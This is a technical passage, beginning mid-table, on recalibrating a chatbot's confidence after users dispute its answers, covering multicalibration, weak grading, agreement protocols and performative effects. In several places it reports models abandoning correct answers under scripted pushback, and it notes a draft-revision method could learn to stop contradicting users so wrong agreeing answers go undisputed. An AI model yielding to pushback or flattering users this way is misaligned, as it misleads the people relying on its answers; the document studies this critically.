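| The dispute ratio is at most L | Accuracy of at least v/(v + (1 − v)L) | At least 68% if L = 1.9, or 50% if L = 4 |
| Disputes carry no information beyond X, and π̂ is accurate | Calibration at every confidence level, or coverage of sets weighted by π̂ | 80%, within the tolerance |

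## Recalibrating after the user has objected

A score computed from X alone cannot reflect what only the user knows. Once the user objects, a program can compute a new score from X and the objection together. The system uses the new score to decide how to reply, and the confidence shown with the answer does not change.

Let O be the text of the objection, and let f′(X, O) be the updated probability that the original answer is correct. The developer collects disputed answers, grades them, and requires

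$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(X,O)\,(Y - f'(X,O)) \mid f'(X,O) = v,\; C = 1\right]\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every level } v.$$

This is the usual multicalibration condition, except that the population includes only disputed answers and groups can depend on the objection, for example on whether the user cited a source. The audit-and-patch procedure still works, because the proof that it terminates doesn't depend on how the groups are defined.

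In the running example of 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, users disputed 100 answers, and 40 of those were right. An updated score of 40% is calibrated on the disputed answers. Suppose 50 of the objections were bare denials, where 30 of the answers were right, and the other 50 cited a source, where 10 were right. Calibrating separately on each kind of objection gives a score of 60% after a bare denial and 20% after a cited source. The average squared error on the 100 disputed answers is 0.40 if the score stays at 80%, 0.24 if it drops to 40% for all of them, and 0.20 with the two separate scores.

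A developer with few graded disputes can instead divide the odds by the dispute ratio, as in the previous section, with a separate ratio for each kind of objection. In this example, users responded with a bare denial to 3.75% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. Dividing by that ratio lowers odds of 4 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. For objections with a source, the ratio is 16 and the odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. If the ratio is the same at every confidence level, the developer needs to estimate only one number for each kind of objection.

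### Confidence after a challenge, without recalibration

Models don't make this update well by themselves. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models trivia questions, then sent each a persuasive message urging it to reconsider. They used token probabilities to estimate the model's confidence in whichever answer it then gave, and measured how well calibrated that confidence was. The table shows ECE on TriviaQA in percentage points.

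| Model | First answer | After the challenge | After the challenge, with a trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

Llama became much more overconfident after the challenge. Across three question sets, in about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just swapped a right answer for a wrong one.

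The probe is a small neural network that maps the model's internal state to a confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained it to match the accuracy of all answers that had similar confidence at the same turn, which amounts to calibration with one group per turn. The probe improved calibration far more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score fell only from 0.222 to 0.200, while a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

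As in other experiments with scripted pushback, the challenge gave no information about whether the answer was correct, so the probe learned how the model responds to being challenged, not how often real users are right.

### Choosing groups from the objection

Alnasser and colleagues provide a list of kinds of objection based on Conversation Analysis, the study of how people take turns and disagree when they talk. They used the list to write the scripted challenges in their experiment.

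| Kind of challenge | What it targets | Example | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." | Facts |
| Evidence or source | The grounds for the claim | "That's baseless." | All tasks |
| Competence | Knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." | All tasks |
| Established knowledge | Agreement with the field | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations, advice |
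| Role | The right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| Accountability | Possible harm | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

Each kind comes in three strengths. A mild factual correction is "I don't think that's quite right".

These six kinds of challenge have some weaknesses as calibration groups. A user who objects to the model's role may have no opinion on whether the advice is correct, so that challenge could have a dispute ratio near 1, or might not count as a dispute at all. The list also leaves out whether the user supplies a rival answer, a reason or a source, which probably matters most. In the repair experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, explaining the problem to models helped them far more than only telling them the answer was wrong. A developer could add groups for these features and combine them with groups from X, such as "the question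 is about a date and the user named a different date".

The categories have also never been applied to messages that real users wrote. Alnasser and colleagues checked how reliably people and a language model could label the *replies* to challenges, but the challenges themselves were templates whose categories were already known. Someone would have to measure how well a classifier can sort real objections before using the categories as groups.

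### Testing whether objections carry information

If disputes provide no information about correctness beyond X, an updated score can't beat a good score computed from X. A developer can test whether they do before paying for thousands of grades. The test described earlier, which pairs cases with nearly identical X, is hard to apply to conversations because few are nearly identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose a test that needs no matching pairs.

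1. Choose a class of models that the developer could realistically use, for example all small decision trees over the available features.
2. Divide the cases into sets within which none of these models is any help. Formally, the covariance between each model's prediction and the outcome is at most α in size within each set. The confidence levels of a suitably multicalibrated score form such sets.
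3. Within each set, compute the covariance between the human's judgment and the outcome. For a chatbot, this is the covariance of C and Y.

If the human's judgment still covaries with the outcome within a set, predicting the outcome from the judgment with a straight line lowers the squared error there by Cov² divided by the variance of the judgment. The judgment lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 and the improvement is at least 4 Cov². In the running example, the covariance is −0.04 and the variance of the judgment C is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the squared error over all 1,000 answers falls by 0.018.

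Alur, Raghavan and Shah also prove that if some yes-or-no model in the class explained everything the human's judgment reveals within a set, the covariance there could be at most √(α/2) in size. A larger covariance therefore means that the human adds information no model in the class can supply. This is hard to show when disputes are rare. With 80% of answers right and 10% disputed, the covariance can't exceed 0.08 in size even if every disputed answer is wrong. For the example's covariance of −0.04 to exceed the bound, α would have to be below 0.0032.

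Their chest X-ray experiment shows what an updated score would look like. The published percentages imply that, of the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms diagnosed with a collapsed lung, 106 (72%) had one. Three radiologists then read the same X-rays.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses overruled | Algorithms were right on | Share right | Dispute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 17 | 49% | 2.7 |
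| 2 | 49 | 29 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 47% | 2.9 |

Over all 500 patients, the radiologists' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the algorithms'. But when a radiologist overruled this diagnosis, the chance that the diagnosis was right fell from 72% to about 50%. Keeping the algorithm's confidence at 72% after an objection would therefore make it badly overconfident, while always switching to the radiologist's answer would be wrong about half the time. The number of overruled diagnoses is small, especially for the third radiologist.

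The sets in the test can be too fine or too coarse. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues studied 2,893 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding and grouped those with identical values on all nine inputs to a standard risk score. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. The doctors' decisions were informative on average, but the groups were too small to tell for which patients. Grouping patients by the risk score alone gave clear results, but only about that score, so a better algorithm might have extracted the same information. Grouping patients whom no shallow decision tree could tell apart was a workable compromise. It reduced more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles to seven sets, and the doctors' judgment still added information.

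For chatbots, the number of answers the developer must grade depends on how those answers are chosen. Suppose that 80% of answers are right and users dispute 10% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. Detecting this difference within one set, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 2,400 graded answers chosen at random. If the developer instead grades equal numbers of disputed and undisputed answers, about 830 are enough.

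### How many disputes a developer needs

Fitting the updated score takes more data, and only disputed answers can be used. If users dispute 10% of answers, collecting n graded disputes requires about 10n logged exchanges (an answer and the user's reply). Estimating the accuracy of one cell (one kind of objection at one confidence level) takes about 400 graded disputes to be within 5 percentage points, or about 100 to be within 10. The table assumes that disputes are spread evenly over the cells.

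| Confidence levels × kinds of objection | Graded disputes for ±10 points | Graded disputes for ±5 points | Exchanges for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 5 × 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 × 6 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 × 6 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 240,000 |

Some kinds of objection will be rarer than others in real disputes. If one kind makes up 2% of disputes, collecting 400 examples of it takes about 20,000 disputes, which means searching about 200,000 exchanges if users dispute one in ten.

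Disputed answers are still easier to find than to grade. Biswas and Lin's rates imply that their logs contain nearly 70,000 challenges, but none of the challenged answers has a grade, and grading 12,000 of them at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Many disputes will also concern things that a grader can't easily check, such as the user's own deadline or workplace.

### Working with unreliable grades

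The obvious way to save money is to let a language model do the grading. If its error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and t the share of wrong answers that it marks right. If the true accuracy in a group is a, the judge marks a share m = sa + t(1 − a) as right, so

$$a = \frac{m - t}{s - t}.$$

With s = 80% and t = 20%, a group in which the judge marks 35% of the answers right has a true accuracy of 25%. The correction divides by s − t = 0.6, which makes sampling errors 1.7 times as large, so the developer needs 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision.

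Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, extend this kind of correction to the whole multicalibration condition. Their method relies on splitting the quantity that an audit measures. If w is a function that picks out a confidence level, then

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,w\,(Y-f)] = P(Y=1)\;\mathbb{E}[g\,w \mid Y=1] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[g\,w\,f].$$

The last term contains no Y, so ungraded answers are enough to estimate it. The other term requires a sample of right answers and the overall share of answers that are right, but no identified wrong answers. Two ungraded pools also work if the developer knows what share of each is right and the shares differ. The answers a model judge marks right and those it marks wrong are two such pools.

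Futami and Ishida prove that, for samples of right and ungraded answers, the error of the corrected estimates shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They also give a patching algorithm that uses these estimates. In their experiments on real data, the estimates could track those from clean labels, and patching with weak labels could improve even models trained on clean labels.

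The method has two requirements that are hard to meet for disputed answers. The developer has to know what share of the answers are right, and nobody has measured this for disputed answers. A random sample of 400 human-graded disputes would estimate it to within 5 points, so the method reduces human grading but doesn't eliminate it. The judge's mistakes must also be unrelated to the groups. Model judges probably fail this requirement, since they do worst when the user has information they lack. Suppose the judge above marks half of the wrong answers right, instead of a fifth, when the user cites a source it can't check. If 20% of those answers are really right, it will mark 56% of them right, and the correction will turn this into 60%. The developer would wrongly conclude that users who cite such sources are usually mistaken. To avoid this, people have to audit the judge separately on each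 kind of objection that matters.

### Using the person's own confidence

A dispute is a crude signal, because "I doubt it" and "I have the document in front of me" both count as C = 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, define the groups by the person's confidence instead. They prove that a sensible person can fail to make the best decisions even with a perfectly calibrated score, and that multicalibrating on that person's confidence fixes this.

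The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. A person has low or high confidence in an answer before seeing the model's score, then decides whether to rely on the answer.

| Model's score | Person's confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 40% | High | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 60% | Low | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 60% | High | 100 | 40 | 40% |

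The score is calibrated, since 200 of the 500 answers at 40% are right and 300 of the 500 at 60%. The person's confidence is also informative, with 60% of answers right when it is high and 47.5% when it is low. The best policy is to rely on the answers in the two middle rows, which gives 680 correct decisions out of 1,000. Someone who trusts an answer more when either the score or their own confidence is higher would not arrive at this policy. If they rely on answers scored 40% when their own confidence is high, they will also rely on answers scored 60% when it is high, and most of those are wrong. They can make at most 660 correct decisions. Multicalibrating on the person's confidence changes the scores to the figures in the last column, and anyone who then relies on answers scored above 50% makes 680 correct decisions.

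A person has only one confidence level at a time, so these groups don't overlap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that the developer can therefore recalibrate each group separately with ordinary binning, without the patching procedure.

They tested the idea on 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or recognising a city in a photo. After seeing the classifier's advice, people outperformed the classifier only in the city task, where the two kinds of confidence conflicted least. Other differences between the tasks could explain this result.

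*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up controlled experiment with 703 participants, 302 of whom only supplied calibration data. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw a model's probability and could change their guess. In one group, the researchers chose which cards to show so that the participants' confidence was misaligned with the model's, meaning that the true chance of red could drop from one case to another even though neither confidence had fallen. Multicalibrating the model's scores with respect to the participants' confidence reduced the largest such drop from 0.20 to 0.12. It also raised the share of participants who ended with the best guess by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong for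 people who had started with the best guess and weak for the rest. In groups whose cards produced little misalignment to begin with, people who had started with a poor guess switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than in the misaligned group. Better alignment therefore seems worth having, but recalibration achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

A chatbot could ask users how sure they are, though many people ask because they don't know the answer. The strength of a user's objection might serve as a rough substitute for their stated confidence.

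### When the conversation continues

A user who hears the updated score may object again. Collina, Goel and colleagues analyse such exchanges as a repeated procedure in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024).

1. Each day brings a new case. The model and the person may have different information about it.
2. The model states a probability, and the person replies with one.
3. They take turns revising until two successive numbers differ by less than a tolerance ε.
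4. Both then learn the true outcome.

Each party has to satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, on the days when the conversation reached a given round, the person had just said about 20%, and the model then said 40%, the outcome has to occur 40% of the time. For the model, this is multicalibration with one group for each range of the person's last number. It is the condition from the start of this section, with a number in place of the objection. The person has to satisfy the same condition with the roles reversed.

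If both parties give calibrated replies, they agree quickly in most conversations, for the same reason that patching must end. A calibrated reply that differs from the previous number by more than ε lowers the squared error by more than ε² in those cases. While more than a share δ of the conversations are still going, each round therefore lowers the overall error by at least ε²δ. Since the error starts at 1 or less, there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. The final numbers are also more accurate than either party's opening number, and more so after longer conversations.

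These worst-case limits are loose. For agreement within 10 points on 90% of days, the bound is 1,000 rounds. It doubles when the calibration is only approximate, and the model may need on the order of a billion days to reach that level of calibration. No user will argue for 1,000 rounds, so the result is mainly useful for its calibration condition, which a developer can enforce for the first few exchanges.

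The condition is weaker than perfect rationality, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner with a correct prior would meet it automatically, but it is still hard for people to meet. A user who answers "completely false" out of annoyance would not meet it, because users would have to give numerical probabilities, learn the outcome of each case, and be right as often as those probabilities imply, whatever the model has just said.

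Part of the guarantee still holds for such users. If only the model is conversation calibrated, its reply is at least as accurate as the number the user has just given, apart from a small error due to rounding and approximate calibration. But without a condition on the user, the reply could be less accurate than the model's opening score. The developer can prevent this by adding groups for the levels of the opening score, because a new score that is calibrated within each of those levels can't have a larger squared error than the opening score.

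Collina and colleagues also give a version for people who don't want to state probabilities. The person names the action they would take, such as ordering a test, and the model replies with the action it recommends. The limit falls to about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example above, but the model needs information about how much the person values each outcome.

### When it pays to reconsider

An updated score is useful if it changes what the model does. One option after an objection is to think again and give a final answer, which may or may not be the original one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when this helps. Let a be the accuracy of the original answers, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Reconsidering changes the accuracy by

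$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k, \qquad \text{which is positive when} \qquad a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows four of the results.

| Model, questions and maximum reply length | c | k | Break-even accuracy | Actual accuracy | Change after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
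| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | 65.8% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | 66.0% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge, 1,024 tokens | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93% | 85.9% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge, 1,024 tokens | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | 76.6% | −1.2 points |

The two small losses could be due to chance. Longer replies, which give the model room to reason, make a large difference. Qwen3-4B corrected an eighth of its wrong MMLU answers with short replies and more than two fifths with long ones, which raised the break-even point from 59% to 76%.

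Because Lee challenged every answer, *a* in these results is the model's overall accuracy. For a deployed chatbot, *a* has to be the accuracy of the disputed answers, because the model reconsiders only when a user objects, so undisputed answers don't affect the gain or loss. The next table applies Qwen3-4B's rates on MMLU with long replies to 100 disputed answers, using accuracies from earlier examples.

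| Accuracy of the disputed answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% (users share a misconception) | 4.8 | 12.1 | −7.4 |
| 80% (no different from the rest) | 8.6 | 10.9 | −2.2 |
| 76% (Huang's rates after a contradiction) | 10.4 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| 70% (Huang's rates after an endorsement) | 13.0 | 9.5 | +3.4 |
| 40% (the first example) | 25.9 | 5.4 | +20.5 |

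A developer who used the overall accuracy of 80% would have the model keep its answers when users dispute them. If only 40% of the disputed answers are right, that policy yields about 20 fewer correct answers per 100 disputes than reconsidering would. With Huang's rates for real users, reconsidering makes little difference.

The updated score can replace a in the rule, so that the model reconsiders when f′(X, O) is below c/(c + k) and otherwise explains why it is keeping its answer. The score then only has to be on the correct side of one threshold, so a developer with few graded disputes can start by checking calibration just above and just below it. The rates c and k also have to be estimated from disputed answers. Lee's rates came from a challenge with no content, and the correction rate should be higher when the user explains the problem.

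The case-by-case rule gains more when the score better separates right answers from wrong ones. Lee tested a similar method, which predicted whether the original answer was right and, if so, adjusted the model's internal state so that it kept the answer. The predictors had an AUC of up to 0.81. For Qwen3-4B, the method raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while a perfect predictor would have raised it by 6.9. Every answer received the same challenge, so the objection itself gave the predictors no information.

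## When the model's answers change which answers are disputed

Every guarantee so far assumes that the chance of a dispute depends only on the question and the answer, but the service also influences it. People who see "95% sure" may object to a claim that they would have let pass at 60%. The wording of an answer matters too, as the conversation logs suggested for refusals, and users have more reason to object if they notice that a model changes its answers easily when challenged. The dispute probability π(X, v) therefore depends on both X and the displayed confidence v. Nobody seems to have measured how displayed confidence changes who objects, so the reaction rates in this section's examples are invented.

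### A patch that moves its own target

Suppose a service shows 80% confidence on 1,000 history answers, of which 900 are right, and on 1,000 tax answers, of which 500 are right. Users dispute 10% of the answers on each topic, whether or not the answers are right. The dispute predictor returns 10% for everything, so it can't separate the topics, and the developer has no topic groups. The disputed answers are right 70% of the time, the same as for all answers, so the developer lowers the confidence to 70%.

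If the model states 70% confidence in a tax answer instead of 80%, most of the people who found 80% too confident stop objecting, but people who dispute history answers keep disputing them as before.

| Confidence shown | History answers disputed | Of these, right | Tax answers disputed | Of these, right | Share of disputed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 70% |
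| 70% | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 83% |

The new score is calibrated on the 200 answers users disputed before the patch, but it is 13 points too low on the 120 they dispute now. Raising it to 83% would bring the tax objections back, and the share of disputed answers that are right would return to 70%. If users change their behaviour at exactly 75%, no single number is calibrated on the disputed answers.

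Adding the two topics as groups solves the problem. Scores of 90% for history and 50% for tax match the accuracy of the disputed answers in each topic, whatever share of the topic's answers users dispute. In general, a score equal to p(X) stays calibrated on the disputed answers however users react to the score, provided they object equally often to right and wrong answers that look alike. If the score is less exact, the developer can add the weight π̂(X, v), which depends on the score, to the collection of groups.

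A service can't estimate π(X, v) from its ordinary logs if it has always shown the same confidence on the same kind of answer. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies decisions that change outcomes, and its learning algorithm needs data in which the decision for each case was made at random. A service could collect similar data by randomly raising or lowering the displayed confidence by a few points, though this would slightly misinform some users.

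### Recalibrating again and again

Predictions that change the outcomes or the population they describe are called *performative*. For example, a bank's scoring rule changes how people fill in their loan applications. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general framework in 2020, in which the population depends on which model is deployed. A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the population that its own deployment produces.

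The obvious way to reach a stable model is to retrain on the newest data until the model stops changing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) restates the condition under which this works, which is that the population must react mildly to a change in the model, relative to how sharply the training objective favours the best model. For a single confidence score, this roughly means that a change of 10 points must shift the accuracy of the disputed answers by less than 10. If a cut of 10 points always raised that accuracy by 5, the score would move from 80% to 70%, then 75%, then 72.5%, and settle near 73%. In the tax example, a cut of 10 points raises the accuracy by 13, so the corrected score alternates between 70% and 83% indefinitely.

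Valdrighi and colleagues also account for missing outcomes, a problem that services would face too. A lender learns whether people repay only if it grants them the loan, and a service may check only the answers that users dispute. Retraining on such data can go badly wrong even if nobody reacts to the model. In their example, the lender never sees outcomes for nine tenths of the applicants, and retraining drives the model to one end of its allowed range when complete data would put it at the other. Their remedy assumes the worst about the missing outcomes, within known limits, and keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one. For a chatbot service, it would be simpler to grade a random sample of undisputed answers as well.

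### What a stable point promises

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, joins this framework to multicalibration. A randomized score is performatively multicalibrated if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,c(X,v)\,(Y-v)\,\right]\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C},$$

where v is the published prediction, Y is an outcome that may depend on it, and each c is a group or weight that may depend on both X and v. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can always find such a score, even if outcomes jump abruptly at some threshold. The learner publishes a prediction, sees the outcome, and adjusts the next prediction to offset the errors so far. The final predictor picks one of these successive scoring rules at random for each case. For 10 weights that vary continuously with v, and a million cases, his bound on ε is about 0.012 with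 95% probability.

The theorem would suit a dispute predictor. If a service softens its wording whenever it expects an objection, the prediction changes the outcome, and the predictor can still be multicalibrated. The theorem applies less directly to confidence scores, because the displayed score doesn't change whether the answer is right. The score does change which answers users dispute, and Perdomo assumes that the distribution of X is fixed. The weight π(X, v) avoids this problem if disputes carry no information about correctness beyond X and v.

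Randomizing also has a drawback. In the tax example, a service could show 75% on half of the answers, chosen at random, and 74.9% on the rest. Of every 160 disputed answers, 120 would be right, which matches the average confidence. But those shown 75% would be right 70% of the time, and those shown 74.9% would be right 83% of the time. A test whose weights vary continuously with v can hardly detect this, because the weights are almost the same at the two scores. Across all answers, disputed or not, the score would also be 5 points too high.

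Perdomo proves that performative multicalibration implies stability, meaning that no alternative in a chosen class has noticeably lower squared error on the data that the published predictions produce. A different predictor might still have had a much lower error on the data it would have produced. In his example, an event's probability is always one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above that. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a hair above it passes every continuous test, but has a squared error of 0.25, about the worst possible here. Forecasting 0% or 100% would have an error of 0.01.

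The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about an AI system that predicts its own environment. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) adds that a perfectly multicalibrated predictor may still yield no useful prediction sets. Stability also may not carry over to new users. In the worst case that Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Performative Learning Theory*, the people in the sample behave as predicted but the wider population does the opposite.

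### Learning as the answers arrive

A service that keeps adjusting its scores is solving an online version of multicalibration. In each round, it sees the question and answer, chooses a score, and then learns whether the answer was right. The total error after T rounds is the sum of the calibration gaps across all confidence levels for the worst group. The online version requires no assumption about where the questions come from, so the questions can change as users react.

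*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (January 2026) proves that this total must grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3) in the worst case. This holds even with only three non-overlapping groups, if membership can depend on the score. In the proof, the forecaster can see each answer's true probability of being right. One group contains the answers scored well above that probability, another those scored well below it, and the third the rest. If the forecaster moves later scores well away from the true probabilities to offset earlier chance errors, those answers fall into the first two groups and add error there. A forecaster that reports the true probabilities still has errors on the third group, because the share of right answers at each score level differs by chance from its expected value.

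Existing algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors, which the table omits along with constants. The last column shows the case where all of the error falls on a group containing a tenth of the answers.

| Graded answers | Total error, order of | Per answer | Inside a group with a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 points | 100 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 point | 10 points |
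| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1 point |

This is the same rate as the 1/ε³ graded answers that multicalibration needs on a fixed dataset. Even an honest forecaster has errors of this order, so a developer who audits a live service shouldn't treat every gap of that size as a fault in the scores.

Calibration is slightly easier for groups that depend only on the question and answer, if there are few of them. The service can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, which matches the best rate for ordinary calibration. That rate is known to be better than T^(2/3), though the proven improvement is extremely small. This approach fails for groups such as "tax answers shown above 75%", because the service doesn't know which algorithm to use until it has chosen the score.

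None of these results covers groups that become known only after the prediction, such as disputed answers, because they define a group as a function of the context and the score. No algorithm could close this gap in general. In the earlier example, where the user disputes only the wrong answers, the total error on the disputed group at 80% confidence is 0.16 × T, so more data doesn't reduce the error per answer.

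The guarantee does cover the updated score, which the service computes after the objection. Each objection can begin a new round in which the context includes the dispute, its text and the original confidence. T is then the number of graded disputes, so 100,000 graded disputes give an average error on the order of 2 points.

### Revising before the user objects

A model can also be trained to prevent disputes. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to draft a response, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft up to three times if the predicted reply is dissatisfied. The user sees only the last draft. A larger model simulated the user in both training and testing. Its replies to the drafts, including the discarded ones, served as training targets.

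The system trained on these replies received 8% fewer user replies on coding tasks and 17% fewer on writing tasks than the same system without that training, and the quality of its work was higher. On maths problems, the number of replies barely changed. The model's predicted replies also shared fewer words with the actual ones in maths than in coding or writing, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that objections to a specific step in a solution are harder to anticipate.

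If a service prevents the disputes it can foresee, a larger share of those that remain will be ones it couldn't. Suppose that users dispute 100 of 1,000 answers given at 80% confidence. Sixty of these answers bluntly contradict the user, and 48 of them are right. The other 40 are disputed by users who have a document the model hasn't seen, and only 8 are right. So 56% of the disputed answers are right. If softer wording prevents the first 60 disputes without changing the claims, only 20% of the answers still disputed are right, and the dispute ratio rises from about 3 to 16. An updated score fitted to the old disputes would then be far too high, and the old dispute predictor would flag answers that users no longer dispute. This effect is inferred from how the method works, and Zeng and colleagues did not test for it.

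The method could also hide errors. It uses a fixed list of phrases to detect dissatisfaction in a predicted reply, and that step doesn't check the draft itself. In maths, the list flagged 95.6% of the simulated user's replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of those to right ones, a ratio of nearly 5. The ratios for Huang's real users were between 1.2 and 1.9, and their objections depended more on being contradicted than on errors. A model that revised its drafts to please them might learn to stop contradicting people, and wrong answers that agree with the user would go undisputed. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

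### Objecting because it works

Users with a stake in the answer, such as someone told that a purchase doesn't qualify for a refund, may object whatever the facts are, especially after learning that the model tends to give way. In the running example, users dispute 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 40% of the disputed answers are right. If a fifth of the users begin to object to everything, the disputes over 1,000 answers will include 192 right answers and 88 wrong ones, so 69% of the disputed answers will be right. If the model's score stays at 40%, it will give up too many correct answers. Once the developer corrects the score, the model gives way less often, and the strategic users have less reason to object. They may then stop, which brings the share of disputed answers that are right back towards 40%, so the score can oscillate as it did in the tax example.

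Kim and Perdomo note that a theory in which predictions change only outcomes doesn't capture *strategic classification*, in which people alter the model's input to get the result they want, as when a user invents a source. Perdomo's theorem about a finished predictor therefore doesn't apply, but the online guarantee does, because it holds even when an opponent chooses the contexts. A score that keeps learning from graded disputes can stay calibrated even when users tailor their objections to it.

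But it may become much less useful. In the earlier example, answers were right 60% of the time after a bare denial and 20% after the user cited a source. If enough people cite invented sources, the calibrated score after a citation rises towards the original 80%, and honest users with real documents can no longer lower it much. The service can limit this by giving weight only to evidence it can check.

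Other methods aim for guarantees that hold despite such behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, recalibrate a model in repeated steps while controlling its error rate throughout, and present this as a safeguard against strategic manipulation. Csillag and colleagues, as described in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, build prediction sets whose guarantees hold under the worst response people could plausibly make. Those sets may be wider than necessary when people react more mildly, and calibrating at the stable point is better if the service ever settles there.
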